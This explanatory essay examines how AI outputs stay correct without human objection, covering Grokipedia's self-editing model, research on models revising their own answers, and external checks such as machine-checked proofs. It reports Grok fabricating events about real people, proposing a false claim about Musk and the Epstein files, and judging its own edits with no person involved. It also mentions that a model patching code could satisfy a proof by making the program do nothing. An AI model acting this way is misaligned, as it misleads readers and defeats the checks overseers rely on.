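# How to make an AI system's outputs more correct when no human is there to object

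## What is lost when nobody can object to an AI system's output?

Large language models, the kind of artificial intelligence behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, produce text in response to text. People use them to write encyclopedia articles, computer code, medical summaries and legal memos, and some of what they produce is wrong. When a person reads each answer, that reader is a rough safeguard who notices a mistake and complains, and the mistake gets fixed. Pushback is an objection like this, from someone who has examined an output and can get the objection acted on.

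A growing share of AI output never reaches a person who can object to it effectively. It may pass from one program to another, go to readers who don't know enough to spot its errors, or draw complaints through a form that nobody monitors. How to keep output correct under those conditions is partly a technical question about models and partly an old question about how institutions catch their own mistakes. Grokipedia, an encyclopedia that a language model writes and edits, is a useful first example because enough of its workings were public for outsiders to measure what happened when objections no longer mattered.

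### An encyclopedia that edited itself

Elon Musk's company xAI, since renamed SpaceXAI, launched Grokipedia on October 27, 2025 as a rival to Wikipedia, with roughly 885,000 articles. Its language model, Grok, generated the articles, hundreds of thousands of them starting from Wikipedia's text, which Wikipedia's license allows anyone to copy. Readers cannot edit the articles, but they can highlight a mistake, propose a change and cite sources. Grok then reviews the proposal, so the model that wrote the article also judges complaints about it. Each article has a public log of suggestions, which shows whether each one is in review, approved, rejected or implemented.

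The Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University collected the site's public feed of edits and found that, for some months, a typical suggestion got a decision in about three minutes, while a shrinking share of suggestions came from people. By early 2026, according to CJR's *Grok Is Now Editing Itself* (2026), Grok was submitting more than three-quarters of them. It accepted about two-thirds of its own suggestions and 70 percent of those from humans.

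Those two rates are close enough to suggest that Grok did not automatically approve its own proposals. After Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez refused an interview with a Fox News host, Grok proposed adding the episode to her entry, then rejected the proposal on the grounds that the episode was a passing quarrel. But an acceptance rate doesn't measure accuracy. On January 31, 2026, a day after the release of a new batch of files on the financier and sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, Grok proposed a line for Musk's entry stating that the files had never mentioned him. The new batch mentioned him several times. CJR does not report what happened to that proposal, but the problem is that no person had to be involved in deciding on it.

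With effort, people could still win an argument with the system. Charlie Savage, a New York Times reporter, found that his Grokipedia entry described articles and controversies that had never existed. He listed the errors in a blog post and asked for corrections. *Fixing Grokipedia's Fake News* (Savage, 2026) recounts how a reader using the pseudonym Virginia Belmont, who had already submitted over a hundred suggestions to the site, pointed Grok to the post. Grok refused to make the corrections, answering that the request was too vague and that the post was a self-published source from the article's subject, who might have a motive to remove criticism.

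Savage concedes that this is a reasonable general policy, but it works badly for invented events because no authoritative source exists to confirm that something never happened. The second attempt therefore challenged a single claim. According to the entry, a National Review writer had accused Savage on August 4, 2020, of quoting selectively in a July 30 article from the plea agreement of Kevin Clinesmith, a former FBI lawyer. Belmont attached a Justice Department press release. The plea agreement dated from August 19, so nobody could have quoted from it in July. Grok deleted the passage. It also accepted Savage's blog post as supporting evidence, on the stated ground that the post came from the subject of the entry, which was the same reason it had given for objecting to the post the first time. Savage continued alone and got most of the other fabrications fixed or removed.

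This route closed in late April 2026. DiResta and Robertson (2026), in *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn’t Tell Anyone*, noticed that suggestions had sat "in review" for more than six weeks. To test whether Grok was avoiding sensitive subjects, they submitted a dull, well-sourced fact, that SpaceX had gone public in June. It joined identical suggestions from other users in the queue. They then gathered 225,496 suggested edits across 34,519 pages and found no decision from the previous three months. On the ChatGPT entry, Grok had approved twelve edits on April 24, the day they were submitted, and had ruled on none since.

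The encyclopedia itself also seems to have stopped changing when the queue froze. DiResta and Robertson compared archived copies of about 480 pages from before and after April 24, and the body text was the same in every one. Junk submissions don't explain the halt, because 97 percent of the submissions were updates of factual information, and before April the system had approved 76.5 percent of such updates. By August, 13,002 suggestions were waiting, and people were still sending about 216 a week. If the waiting suggestions were as good as the earlier ones, Grok would have accepted more than nine thousand of them. xAI made no announcement, and one frequent contributor wrote that an xAI employee had acknowledged his complaint but could offer no news.

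The log also had problems, which began before the halt. Each suggestion was tied to a particular passage, and a mass rewrite of the encyclopedia on March 14 seems to have broken those ties. Suggestions once listed as accepted were now listed as rejected, with the error message "Highlighted section not found", but in several cases the corrections had survived. For example, ten edits to the entry for the actress Prunella Scales were approved in launch week. Nine of them now appeared as rejected, even though the article seemed to contain the requested changes.

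Editing resumed at the end of September. According to IT之家's *马斯克的AI维基百科Grokipedia推出v0.3版本* (2026), a Chinese technology news item of October 1, version 0.3 followed, with a new logo and redesigned home and live-edit pages. Alexios Mantzarlis of the publication Indicator looked up ten countries whose leadership had changed during the freeze, and reported in Silverman's *Briefing* (2026) that eight of the pages had the wrong head of government. The United Kingdom's page still listed Keir Starmer as prime minister, although Andy Burnham had taken over in July and Wikipedia's editors had made the change the same day.

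A month later the journalist Bill Adair, who founded the fact-checking site PolitiFact, read Grokipedia's entry about him. In *Elon Musk's Grokipedia is littered with mistakes*, Adair (2026) counts 32 errors in the 5,600-word article, which was labeled "fact-checked by Grok". A separate entry had merged him with a minor league baseball player who died in 2002. He had no complaint about the accuracy of Wikipedia's 700 words on him. He still thinks Wikipedia's editors could learn something from Grokipedia, because Grok is good at finding obscure details.

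### What an objection supplies

An objection that counts does three jobs, and Grokipedia lost them at different times.

An objection signals that something is wrong. Savage knew he had never written the July article, but Grok had nothing to contradict the claim that he had until Belmont supplied a date. The signal was valuable because it came from outside the process that had made the error. A proposal that Grok makes to itself can bring in new material, since it seems to draw on the day's news and trending topics on the social network X, but the same model then interprets that material. During the freeze, people still sent plenty of signals, but no one received them.

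An objection can also lead to a correction and make the person responsible for the error lose standing. On Wikipedia, other editors undo bad changes in public, and administrators can block a person who keeps making them. Grok had no comparable standing to lose. Any pressure had to fall on the company, which could ignore it, and from April to September the text was not even corrected.

Finally, an objection leaves a record. The next person to look at a passage can see that someone has already questioned it, what evidence they brought and how the matter ended. The record keeps an error from coming back, or at least lets people notice when it does. The relabeled entries damaged this record even where the articles were right. Anyone who consulted the log for Prunella Scales, whether a human reader or a later version of Grok, would have concluded that nine sound corrections had failed review.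 DiResta and Robertson call the log "not entirely stable or reliable", which understates the problem, since its verdicts changed after the fact.

Not every objection is a good one. The Tow Center's data contain vandalism, spam and attempts to slant articles politically, alongside genuine corrections. A system that accepted every objection would soon be less accurate than one that ignored them all. Grok's first answer to Belmont was factually wrong, but its demand for independent evidence was sound. Objections improve an output only if something can separate the good ones from the bad, which requires more knowledge than the author had, or at least different evidence.

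### Unread, beyond judging, or without effect

Pushback can fail for quite different reasons, and a cure for one may do nothing for another.

Sometimes nobody reads the output. Grokipedia has over six million articles, and DiResta and Robertson found that while the entries on Musk or Taylor Swift draw millions of views, millions of minor pages get none. An error there could last indefinitely without anyone being negligent. Output that people don't read can still affect them. In March 2026, Ahrefs, a company that tracks web search, counted roughly 356,000 citations of Grokipedia in the answers of AI systems, most often ChatGPT and Google's AI Mode, compared with about 25 million of Wikipedia. An outdated sentence on a page with no human visitors can therefore end up in an answer that someone relies on, without the surrounding text that might have made a careful reader suspicious. The same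 thing happens on a smaller scale whenever a company has a model sort its mail overnight and feeds the results straight into a database.

In other cases, someone reads the output but cannot judge it. Adair could find 32 errors because the article was about him. A student who looked him up would have seen a long, confident article labeled as fact-checked. Citations sometimes help such a reader, but when PolitiFact examined Grokipedia in November 2025, it found that passages that differed from Wikipedia's had no references, had citations that did not support them, or introduced misleading or opinionated claims. A reader would have had to open the sources to find this out, and hardly anyone does that for an encyclopedia. Paying reviewers solves only part of the problem, because they tend to check less carefully when most of what they see is fine.

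Sometimes a competent reader objects and nothing happens, as with the 13,002 suggestions. This is the most wasteful of the failures, because someone has already done the hard work of finding the error. Thirteen people made nearly 40,000 of the human edit requests in the sample, or 42.6 percent, and the busiest of them submitted more than 8,000. The failure is also hard to see from outside, because a submission form looks the same whether or not anything is done with the submissions. It took an investigation of several hundred thousand edits to establish that submissions to this one had no effect.

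An unread page needs someone or something to examine it, and readers who cannot judge a page need evidence in a form they can check. Neither would have helped Grokipedia's contributors in May, who had examined the text and had the evidence but had no power over the result.

### Being right and being answerable

Correctness and accountability are two goals that are easy to confuse. An output is correct if it is true or does what someone needed it to do. Accountability is a property of the arrangement around the output. An accountable arrangement is one where people can trace an error to its origin, someone must answer for it, and the error has consequences.

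Correctness and accountability can exist without each other. A Grokipedia article that reproduces a good Wikipedia article is correct even if nobody is answerable for it. A newspaper that misstates a date, prints a correction the next day and names its editor on the masthead is accountable even though it was wrong. Readers usually care about correctness. Accountability matters because readers often can't tell whether a text is correct as they read it, and an institution that has to trace its errors and face consequences for them has a reason to make fewer and to find the ones it made.

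Grokipedia did badly on every part of that definition in the summer of 2026. The altered log made errors and corrections hard to trace. The Columbia Journalism Review had been unable to reach xAI for comment in February, and contributors who asked in the spring got no explanation. As for consequences, the site drew an estimated 6.7 million visits in June while its text was frozen. Wikipedia has plenty of errors too, but anyone can inspect its edit histories, reversals and arguments. DiResta and Robertson's main charge against Grokipedia is that it lacks this openness. For them, the question is partly how accurate such a system is at a given moment, and partly whether outsiders can observe its behavior over time and whether its record is stable enough to hold it to account.

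In all of this, the party that could be held accountable was a company. It is much less clear whether the model itself could be, since accountability seems to require an agent that lasts long enough to bear the consequences.

### How a model makes errors, and why they return

How an objection affects a language model depends on how the model works in use. The model is built around a very large set of numbers called weights. Training adjusts these repeatedly until the model is good at predicting text and at producing the kind of answers its developers reward. After training, the weights stay fixed. To answer a question, the computer uses the weights and the text it has received to calculate a probability for every possible next piece of text (a word or part of a word). It picks one, adds it to the end of the text, and repeats the calculation.

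The model's choice of words usually involves chance, so two answers to the same question may differ in wording or substance. An error that comes and goes between runs is a random error. A systematic error appears in most or all runs because the model's weights favor it, for example because the training text contained a common misconception or training rewarded a certain slant.

The difference decides how much repetition can achieve. Take two models that each answer 80 percent of questions correctly. The first makes only random errors: on every question, each run has a 20 percent chance of being wrong, independently of the others. Ask it five times and take the majority answer. A wrong majority needs at least three wrong runs out of five, and the chance of that is

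10 × 0.2³ × 0.8² + 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 + 0.2⁵ ≈ 0.058,

or about 6 percent even if all the wrong runs happen to agree with one another. With eleven runs it falls to about 1 percent. The second model makes only systematic errors: it is right every time on 80 percent of the questions and wrong every time on the rest. Five runs, or five hundred, leave it wrong on 20 percent. Worse, its runs agree perfectly on the questions it gets wrong, so its consistency looks like confidence. Real models make errors of both kinds, and a single answer does not reveal which kind a reader has in front of them.

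Grok's two verdicts on Savage's blog post show how hard it is to tell random errors from systematic ones. The reversal may have been chance, but the second request was narrower than the first and came with a government document, so the change of input may fully explain it. Only someone who had submitted the identical request several times could say. Savage suspected that the original fabrications had a systematic cause. He thought Grok was searching hard for conservative criticism of him and made some up where there was none. If he was right, running the article through Grok again would have produced different fabrications with the same slant, and "fact-checked by Grok" would have offered little protection against them. Publication also makes the two kinds of error harder to tell apart, because a random error in an article that Grok generated once appears to every visitor until somebody changes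 the page.

A model's context is the text it receives with each request. It typically includes instructions from the company that runs the service, the conversation so far, and any documents or search results the software has added. In a chat, the software sends the earlier exchanges again with every new message, which is why a model can seem to remember what a user told it a minute ago. An objection therefore becomes part of the context and affects later answers in the same session. The next session starts with the same weights and a new context that doesn't include the objection, so if the error was systematic, the model is as likely to make it as before.

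A correction outlasts the session only if someone stores it. Many services now save notes about a user and insert them into later contexts, and developers can use past conversations to train the next model. Grokipedia stored corrections more simply, in the articles themselves. When Grok deleted the passage about the plea agreement, the deletion remained in the page, but the weights that had produced the fabrication did not change. Any wholesale rewrite is therefore risky. The one on March 14 could have undone months of corrections, though evidence from the Prunella Scales entry suggests that the text survived better than the log did.

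Developers and researchers have proposed several substitutes for a person who would object. Some proposals check the answer itself, by telling the model to recheck it, testing it with a proof checker, a program run or a source, or having a second model look for faults in it. Others involve recording the system's claims so that someone can score them later, or storing corrections where later sessions will find them.

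## Can a model find its own mistakes if it is told to look again?

The easiest way to replace a human objector is to have the model check its own answer. Software can send every answer back to the model with an instruction to look for mistakes, without anyone reading either version. Researchers call this intrinsic self-correction if the model gets no new outside information, such as search results, a program's output or a hint that the first answer was wrong. The only difference on the second pass is that the model's context also contains its first answer and the request to check it.

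A model that reconsiders a right answer sometimes replaces it with a wrong one. Whether revision makes its answers more correct depends on how often that happens.

### The arithmetic of a second look

Let *a* be the share of first answers that are right, *f* the share of wrong answers that revision fixes, and *b* the share of right answers that it breaks. Then

accuracy after revision = a(1 − b) + (1 − a)f.

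The first term counts the right answers that survive and the second counts the wrong ones that the model repairs. Revision raises accuracy only if the repairs, (1 − a)f, outnumber the losses, ab, which means that

f/b > a/(1 − a).

To gain accuracy from a second look, a model that is right half the time only has to fix wrong answers at a higher rate than it breaks right ones. A model that is right 90 percent of the time has nine right answers for every wrong one, so its fixing rate must be more than nine times its breaking rate. At 99 percent, it must be more than 99 times. Suppose a model gets 900 of 1,000 questions right, then fixes 40 percent of its wrong answers and breaks 5 percent of its right ones. It gains 40 right answers and loses 45, so its score falls to 895.

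The same condition gives a break-even accuracy of f/(f + b), which is 89 percent in this example. Revision helps a model that starts below that level and hurts one that starts above it. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows that repeated revision moves accuracy toward the break-even level. If f and b stay the same from round to round, each round multiplies the distance to that level by 1 − f − b, so accuracy approaches 89 percent whether it starts at 60 or 95. Yang, Zhang and colleagues asked eight models to reconsider their answers over five rounds, and the accuracy curves followed the prediction closely. When they artificially changed the starting accuracy, the model still ended at about the same final accuracy.

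### Early successes that depended on the answer key

By 2023 several research groups had reported large gains from having models criticize and revise their own work. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, found that in some of these experiments the software compared each answer with the answer key and stopped revising as soon as the answer was right. This sets b to zero in the formula, so revision can only help, but it requires someone to know the answers already.

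GPT-4's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, rose from 95.5 to 97.5 percent when the answer key was used to determine when to stop revising. When the model had to decide for itself whether to keep its answer, accuracy fell to 91.5 percent after one round of revision and 89 percent after two. The GPT-4 figures come from 200 questions, so the first drop amounts to only eight answers, but other models and other wordings of the instruction also lost accuracy. GPT-3.5 had one of the steepest drops, from 75.8 to 38.1 percent after one round on multiple-choice questions about everyday life. The wrong options on that test often look relevant, and asking the model to look for problems seems to have pushed it toward picking a different option. Huang and colleagues concluded that the models could not properly judge whether their own reasoning was correct.

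They also found a subtler flaw in an earlier study, which had tested whether the model could work a list of given words into its text. That study reported that revision raised the score from 44 to 67, but its first prompt left out instructions that the revision prompt included. With those instructions in the first prompt, the first attempt scored 81.8 and revision lowered it to 75.1.

Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) surveyed the field in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* and found flaws in many of its best-known results. They concluded that no major study had shown a model improving its own answers to general tasks through prompting alone under fair conditions. They made an exception for tasks in which checking an answer is much easier than producing one. For instance, a model asked to name politicians born in New York can then check each name on its list separately.

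A later benchmark is more favorable to revision, though weak first attempts may explain part of the difference. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (Tie, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared eleven correction methods on a collection called CorrectBench. In one of the intrinsic methods, chain-of-verification, the model writes questions that would test its answer, answers them and then revises. Averaged over several models, this raised accuracy on GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, from 18.6 to 37.4 percent, while accuracy on commonsense questions fell from 80 to 78.5 percent. GPQA normally offers four options, so guessing would score about 25 percent. The first attempts scored below that, which suggests that something besides the difficulty of the science was wrong with them.

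Tie and colleagues also measured f and b for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on three hard tests. Chain-of-verification fixed 40.8 percent of its wrong answers and broke 7.5 percent of its right ones, a result they count as a success. By the formula, revision at those rates raises accuracy only if the model starts below about 84 percent. Claude started at 32 percent on GPQA, so revision could help a lot. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, it started at 88 percent and its rates on that test break even at 89, so revision could add almost nothing. Some procedures do much worse. Four rounds of plain self-refinement, a baseline in *A Training-Free Regeneration Paradigm* (2026), fixed 8.8 percent of wrong answers and broke 14 percent of right ones. Those rates would help only a model that was right less than 39 percent of the time.

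### Problems that are easier to check than to solve

*When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, June 2026) tested the exception that the survey had allowed for. It covered five models and six benchmarks, including a kind of logic problem called Boolean satisfiability (SAT). A SAT problem lists conditions such as "x1 is true, or x2 is false, or x5 is true", and the task is to set each variable to true or false so that every condition is met. Finding a solution may take a long search, but checking one only requires reading down the list.

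All five models improved on SAT, and on average revision removed about two-thirds of their errors. DeepSeek V3.1 got 78.6 percent of the problems right at first. Revision turned wrong answers into right ones on 14.5 percent of all problems and right ones into wrong ones on 0.4 percent:

78.6 + 14.5 − 0.4 = 92.7.

Of the 234 problems, the model initially got 184 right and 50 wrong. Revision fixed 34 of the 50 wrong answers, so f is 68 percent, and broke one of the 184 right answers, so b is about half a percent. At those rates, revision would still improve the accuracy of a model that was right 99 percent of the time.

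Claude Haiku 4.5 had a very different result on the multiple-choice part of BBEH, a collection of hard reasoning tasks:

35.0 + 12.75 − 13.25 = 34.5.

When the model revised its answers to 400 questions, it corrected 51 wrong answers and replaced 53 right ones with wrong ones. Those 53 were more than a third of the 140 answers it had originally gotten right. Overall accuracy fell by half a point. A company that tracked only that figure would conclude that revision had done nothing, when it had changed whether the answer was right on about a quarter of the questions.

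Results on the other benchmarks were positive overall, but smaller and less consistent. In the word game Codenames, a player gives a one-word clue to a group of target words. When told to reconsider, Claude Haiku changed its clue on 98.7 percent of turns, as if it had been told to change it, and its score fell.

Stav and colleagues had two other models rate how easy it was to check answers to each of BBEH's 23 kinds of problem. Problems with easier-to-check answers tended to gain more, with a rank correlation of 0.65, where 1 would be an exact match in order. Scores rose 7.9 points on sorting words and fell 4.3 on recommending movies. The relationship was loose, though, as logic-grid puzzles gained the most, 16.2 points, with a middling rating for ease of checking and a very high one for the amount of reasoning needed.

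The old objection about unequal prompts also applies here, though less strongly. The first SAT prompt asks for an assignment that meets every condition, while the second also says to go through the conditions one at a time. Stav and colleagues made sure that the second prompt contains no new facts about the problem, but the experiment can't separate the effect of looking twice from the effect of clearer instructions. This hardly matters to someone running a system without human readers, since the gain is real either way, though a single pass with the clearer instructions may be enough to get it.

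### The same mistake under someone else's name

A model may leave an error uncorrected because it lacks the knowledge to correct it, or because it has the knowledge and fails to use it. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) separates these possibilities by planting the same error in two places. In one version, the user asks what 1 + 1 is and adds that the answer is 3. In the other, the user asks only the question, and the software inserts "The answer is 3" as the beginning of the model's own reply, then lets the model continue. The two versions use the same words and differ only in the marker that shows who is speaking.

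Tsui's measure, the blind spot, is one minus the ratio of a model's accuracy when an error is in its own text to its accuracy when the same error is in the user's. A model that recovers from 80 percent of users' errors but only 28 percent of the same errors in its own text has a blind spot of 65 percent. Tsui found an average blind spot of 64.5 percent across 14 non-reasoning models, on tasks ranging from trivial sums to multi-step mathematics. Reasoning models are trained to write out long working, including false starts, before they answer. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) describes a similar experiment, in which every model sometimes recovered from planted errors, but all except the reasoning model R1 lost a great deal of accuracy.

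Adding the word "Wait" after the planted error shrank the blind spot by 89.3 percent on average. In ordinary writing, "Wait" often comes before someone changes their mind, and the model continues accordingly. The data that developers use to turn a raw model into an assistant contain few changes of mind. In several widely used collections, the typical example has no words like "Wait", presumably because people prefer polished answers. When Tsui trained one small model further on 5,306 examples of reasoning that included self-corrections, its blind spot shrank by 76 percent. The model got better at catching mathematical errors even though most of those examples had nothing to do with mathematics.

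A model might correct more of its mistakes if we show it its own output as if someone else had written it, or add "Wait" to every output. Both are easy to do, but there are two reasons to expect smaller gains than those reported.

Every item in Tsui's test contains an error, so the test can measure f but not b. A word that makes a model doubt itself will also make it doubt right answers. In an example from *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026), the reasoning model R1-32B correctly arrived at 220 on a counting problem from a mathematics competition. When allowed to write more, it continued with "Wait, I should double-check", decided that it had counted some cases twice and changed its answer to 198. In 54 of 80 sampled cases where the same model went from right to wrong when allowed to write more, it abandoned a correct answer in this way.

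Most of the planted errors are also mistakes that the model would not have made itself and can recognize as soon as something prompts it to look. Tsui repeated the test with errors that models had made and left uncorrected. When Tsui presented these errors as a user's, the models caught between 4.3 and 10.8 percent of them. So the blind spot exists for models' own errors too, but removing it would leave at least 89 percent of them uncorrected.

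### Better models have harder errors left

Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, found that a stronger model fixed a smaller share of its own errors than two weaker ones on 500 of the harder GSM8K problems, and calls this the accuracy-correction paradox. DeepSeek's chat model got 94 percent right and fixed 5 of its 30 errors, or 16.7 percent. GPT-3.5 got 66 percent right and fixed 26.8 percent of its errors, and Claude 3 Haiku got 70 percent right and fixed 29.1 percent. Li's explanation is that the stronger model no longer makes the easy mistakes. By the models' own classification, 62 percent of GPT-3.5's errors were slips in calculation, against 22 percent of DeepSeek's, which more often came from misreading the problem or reasoning badly.

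The explanation is plausible, but the evidence is thin. With only 30 errors, DeepSeek's true fixing rate could be anywhere from 6 to 35 percent, a range that covers the other two models' results. All three models are old, and they sorted their own errors into types. A bigger worry than the paradox is that revision might also break right answers. DeepSeek had 470 of them, so breaking six would have outweighed its five repairs. Li asked for revisions only of wrong answers, so nobody knows whether DeepSeek would have broken that many.

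*When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, September 2026) counts both repairs and losses for 29 open-weight models, including reasoning models. The tests were GSM8K, BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage), and questions about whether a set of correlations supports a causal claim. Revision lowered accuracy in 39 of the 82 combinations of model and test, including 20 of the 28 on BoolQ. The table shows some of Zhang's results alongside the two rows from Stav and colleagues.

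| Model and test | Right at first | Wrong answers fixed | Right answers broken | Break-even accuracy | Right after revision | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1, SAT | 78.6% | 68% | 0.5% | 99% | 92.7% | Stav and colleagues |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, BBEH multiple choice | 35.0% | 20% | 38% | 34% | 34.5% | Stav and colleagues |
| Llama 3.1 70B, BoolQ | 89.3% | 35% | 5.4% | 87% | 88.2% | Zhang |
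| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B (reasoning), GSM8K | 79.5% | 48% | 4.2% | 92% | 86.1% | Zhang |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus (reasoning), GSM8K | 92.5% | 27% | 2.5% | 91% | 92.2% | Zhang |

In the last row, Phi-4 fixed its wrong answers at more than ten times the rate at which it broke right ones, but still ended with four fewer right answers. So many of its first answers were right that the ratio had to exceed twelve for it to gain. A difference of four could easily be chance, and about half of its first attempts hit a limit on the length of its working. Even so, a model that starts out this accurate would need to be unusually reliable at leaving right answers alone to gain anything from looking again.

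Zhang's largest gains need the same caution as the early ones. Llama 3.1 8B went from 17.4 to 43 percent on GSM8K, but Tie and colleagues measured about 82 percent for the same model on a sample of the same test. Zhang's procedure evidently lowered the model's accuracy on the first attempt, and revision recovered only part of the loss. The wording of the request also mattered. Across eleven models on BoolQ, all five instructions that Zhang tried lowered average accuracy. A neutral instruction lowered it the least, and those that pressed the model to switch its answer made more right answers wrong than wrong answers right.

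A separate request to check may add little for reasoning models, because they already reconsider as they work. They had little or no blind spot in Tsui's test, and Tie and colleagues found that further correction methods gave them only marginal gains. Much of their built-in checking also accomplishes little. *First Try Matters* (2025) finds that most of what such models write after reaching a first candidate answer confirms that answer. In most cases, fewer than 2 percent of these reflections turned a wrong answer into a right one.

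Evidence on the strongest current systems is scarce. Zhang did not test the leading commercial models. Stav and colleagues' results for their strongest model, listed as Gemini Pro, combine two versions because Google withdrew one during the study. The model's score rose from 97 to 100 percent on SAT. It also rose by about one point on BBEH's multiple-choice questions and on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, but those gains were too small to rule out chance. On Humanity's Last Exam, the model changed more than a quarter of its right answers to wrong ones.

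### Why systematic errors survive a second look

Imagine that a second look is nothing more than a fresh attempt, and take a question that the model gets right with probability p. A fresh attempt fixes a wrong answer with probability p and breaks a right one with probability 1 − p. Accuracy afterward is

p × p + (1 − p) × p = p,

exactly what it was before. Trying again and keeping the latest answer gains nothing. (Taking a vote over many attempts is different, and *Refining Over Resampling* (2026) points out that a vote can also cancel isolated bad revisions.) To do better than this, a model has to recognize a right answer more reliably than it produces one.

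A model can often find its random errors by looking again. If it usually multiplies correctly but made a mistake this time, redoing the multiplication will probably give a different result, and the conflict shows that something is wrong. If the first answer was right, the second will probably match it. So f is high and b is low.

If an error is systematic, the second calculation repeats it and appears to confirm the first. The weights that made the wrong answer likely also make the model likely to judge it correct on review. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured this on trivia and science questions. They called an error self-consistent if the model gave the same wrong answer in all of 15 extra samples. They then asked models whether their answers were true and checked how well the responses separated right answers from wrong ones. Given one right and one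 wrong answer to science questions, Llama 3.1 8B would rate the right one higher about 76 percent of the time if the error varied between samples, but only 63 percent if it was self-consistent. Guessing would achieve 50 percent. In larger models, the varying errors were much rarer, but the self-consistent ones were about as common. As models improve, a growing share of their remaining errors is therefore of the kind they are worse at detecting, which fits Li's result.

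Small models may fail to correct their mistakes even after they are shown the right answer. In *More Yap Less Meaning*, Igitkhanian and Arakelyan (2026) showed models their wrong reasoning together with the correct answer, and asked them to write themselves a hint that did not reveal the answer. When the models tried again with their hints, accuracy rose by an average of only 4.4 percent.

A model can sometimes detect an error that it makes repeatedly, as SAT shows. It may fail to find a valid assignment every time it tries and still see that a particular assignment breaks the fourth condition, because reading a condition does not depend on whatever went wrong in the search. Many factual questions don't give the model a separate way to check its answer. When Grok stated that Charlie Savage had written about a plea agreement in July 2020, the sentence did not contradict itself, and it took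 a date in a Justice Department press release to expose the error. A model that found the claim plausible enough to write would probably also find it plausible enough to approve.

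## What can a check outside the model establish?

An external check tests an output using something other than a model's opinion, such as a proof checker, a run of a program, a document or a measuring instrument. The press release that exposed Grok's error is an example, since its contents did not depend on what Grok found plausible. Software can carry out many of these checks without human supervision. But a pass shows only that the output met that test, and some tests prove far more than others.

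Suppose a model writes this report for the owner of a warehouse:

> Replacing the 400 lamps with LEDs would save 48,000 kilowatt-hours a year. According to the manufacturer's data sheet, the new lamps last 50,000 hours. The company should replace all 400 old lamps this year.

The calculation assumes that each new lamp draws 40 watts less than the old one and runs for 3,000 hours a year, so the annual saving is 400 × 40 × 3,000 = 48 million watt-hours, or 48,000 kilowatt-hours. The table shows five kinds of check applied to the report, starting with the one that covers the most cases when the report passes it.

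| Check | What a pass would show | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-checked proof | The program that computes savings multiplies correctly for every input in its range | Whether the model gave it the right figures |
| Test run | The program gives the known answer for the figures tried | All other figures |
| Fixed rule | The lamps pay for themselves within the company's three-year limit | Whether three years is a sensible limit |
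| Comparison with a source | The data sheet contains the figure of 50,000 hours | Whether the lamps last that long in this warehouse |
| Measurement | Forty new lamps used 400 kilowatt-hours less in a month | Whether the other lamps and other months will be similar |

These five checks can't establish whether the recommendation is right. If the lease runs out in the spring, the owner should probably keep the old lamps even if the report passes them all.

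A check that covers few cases can still be the most useful one. A month of meter readings could show that the lamps burn for only 2,000 hours a year, which a proof about multiplication could not. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, accordingly ranks physical measurement much higher than this table does, alongside program tests and just below formal proof. It puts human judgment and model opinion in the lowest band.

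### Machine-checked proof

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program meets a precise written requirement, called its specification. The proof is written in a formal language, and a proof checker such as Rocq or Lean confirms that each step follows from earlier ones by a rule of logic. Testing whether n + n is even for the first thousand whole numbers covers only those thousand cases, while a proof covers every whole number.

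Language models suit the work of writing proofs because their mistakes do little harm. Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction* that the checker rejects any invalid proof and makes the model try again, so nobody has to trust the model or read the proof. Until recently the obstacle was labor. Experts spent about twenty person-years verifying seL4, a small operating system kernel.

In October 2026, Anthropic and a company called Theorem showed how much less work formal verification had come to require. According to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, which are collections of functions that other programs call. Nobody had to write specifications, because the project reused the libraries' fuzz harnesses. Fuzzing means giving software random inputs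 to see whether it crashes, and a harness is the small program that passes each input to the library.

In *Pre-QED* (Lim, Tu and colleagues, 2026), the system compiles a library and its harness into a single program for RISC-V, a type of processor, and adds code that turns an invalid memory access into a crash. From this program and a mathematical model of the processor and operating system, software generates a theorem stating that the program never crashes. Claude writes a proof and Rocq checks it. When Claude ran into a real bug, it patched the library and proved the theorem for the patched version. The easiest way to prevent crashes is to make the program do nothing, so the team penalized patches and audited them all. The work uncovered hundreds of bugs, including some that only inputs of tens of megabytes would trigger.

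The proofs cover 239 harnesses. They show that for every input smaller than 64 megabytes, the program ends normally, with no invalid memory access and no failed internal check, however the modeled operating system responds. Some harnesses also test whether compressing and then decompressing a file returns the original, and the proofs cover that too. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian technology news item, reports that the proofs total about 180 million lines. It also reports that Claude proved that the Linux kernel's version of the compression library zlib follows the published standard for its format, which is a much stronger property than not crashing.

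The proofs apply only to single-threaded programs on RISC-V, a processor type that few ordinary computers use. A week later, the security firm Zellic announced a proof of this end-to-end kind for x86, the processor type in most PCs and servers. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, believes it is the first published for x86. The proofs also depend on the hardware model being correct. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) reports that AI agents helped verify xv6, a small teaching operating system, in 102 days, with 1.6 million lines of proof for 6,657 lines of code. The project found 11 bugs in xv6 and one in the RISC-V model it used.

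A more serious limit is that each proof covers a library only as its harness uses it. Lim and colleagues illustrate this with a small library they wrote, which opens a stream of data, reads from it and closes it. The harness reads once, and the proof that the library never crashes succeeds. But another program might read the stream in pieces, which is a normal way to use such a library. Suppose it opens a 64-byte stream, reads 40 bytes and then asks for 40 more. The library compares the request with the total size of the stream instead of the 24 bytes that remain, so it reads 16 bytes of memory beyond the end.

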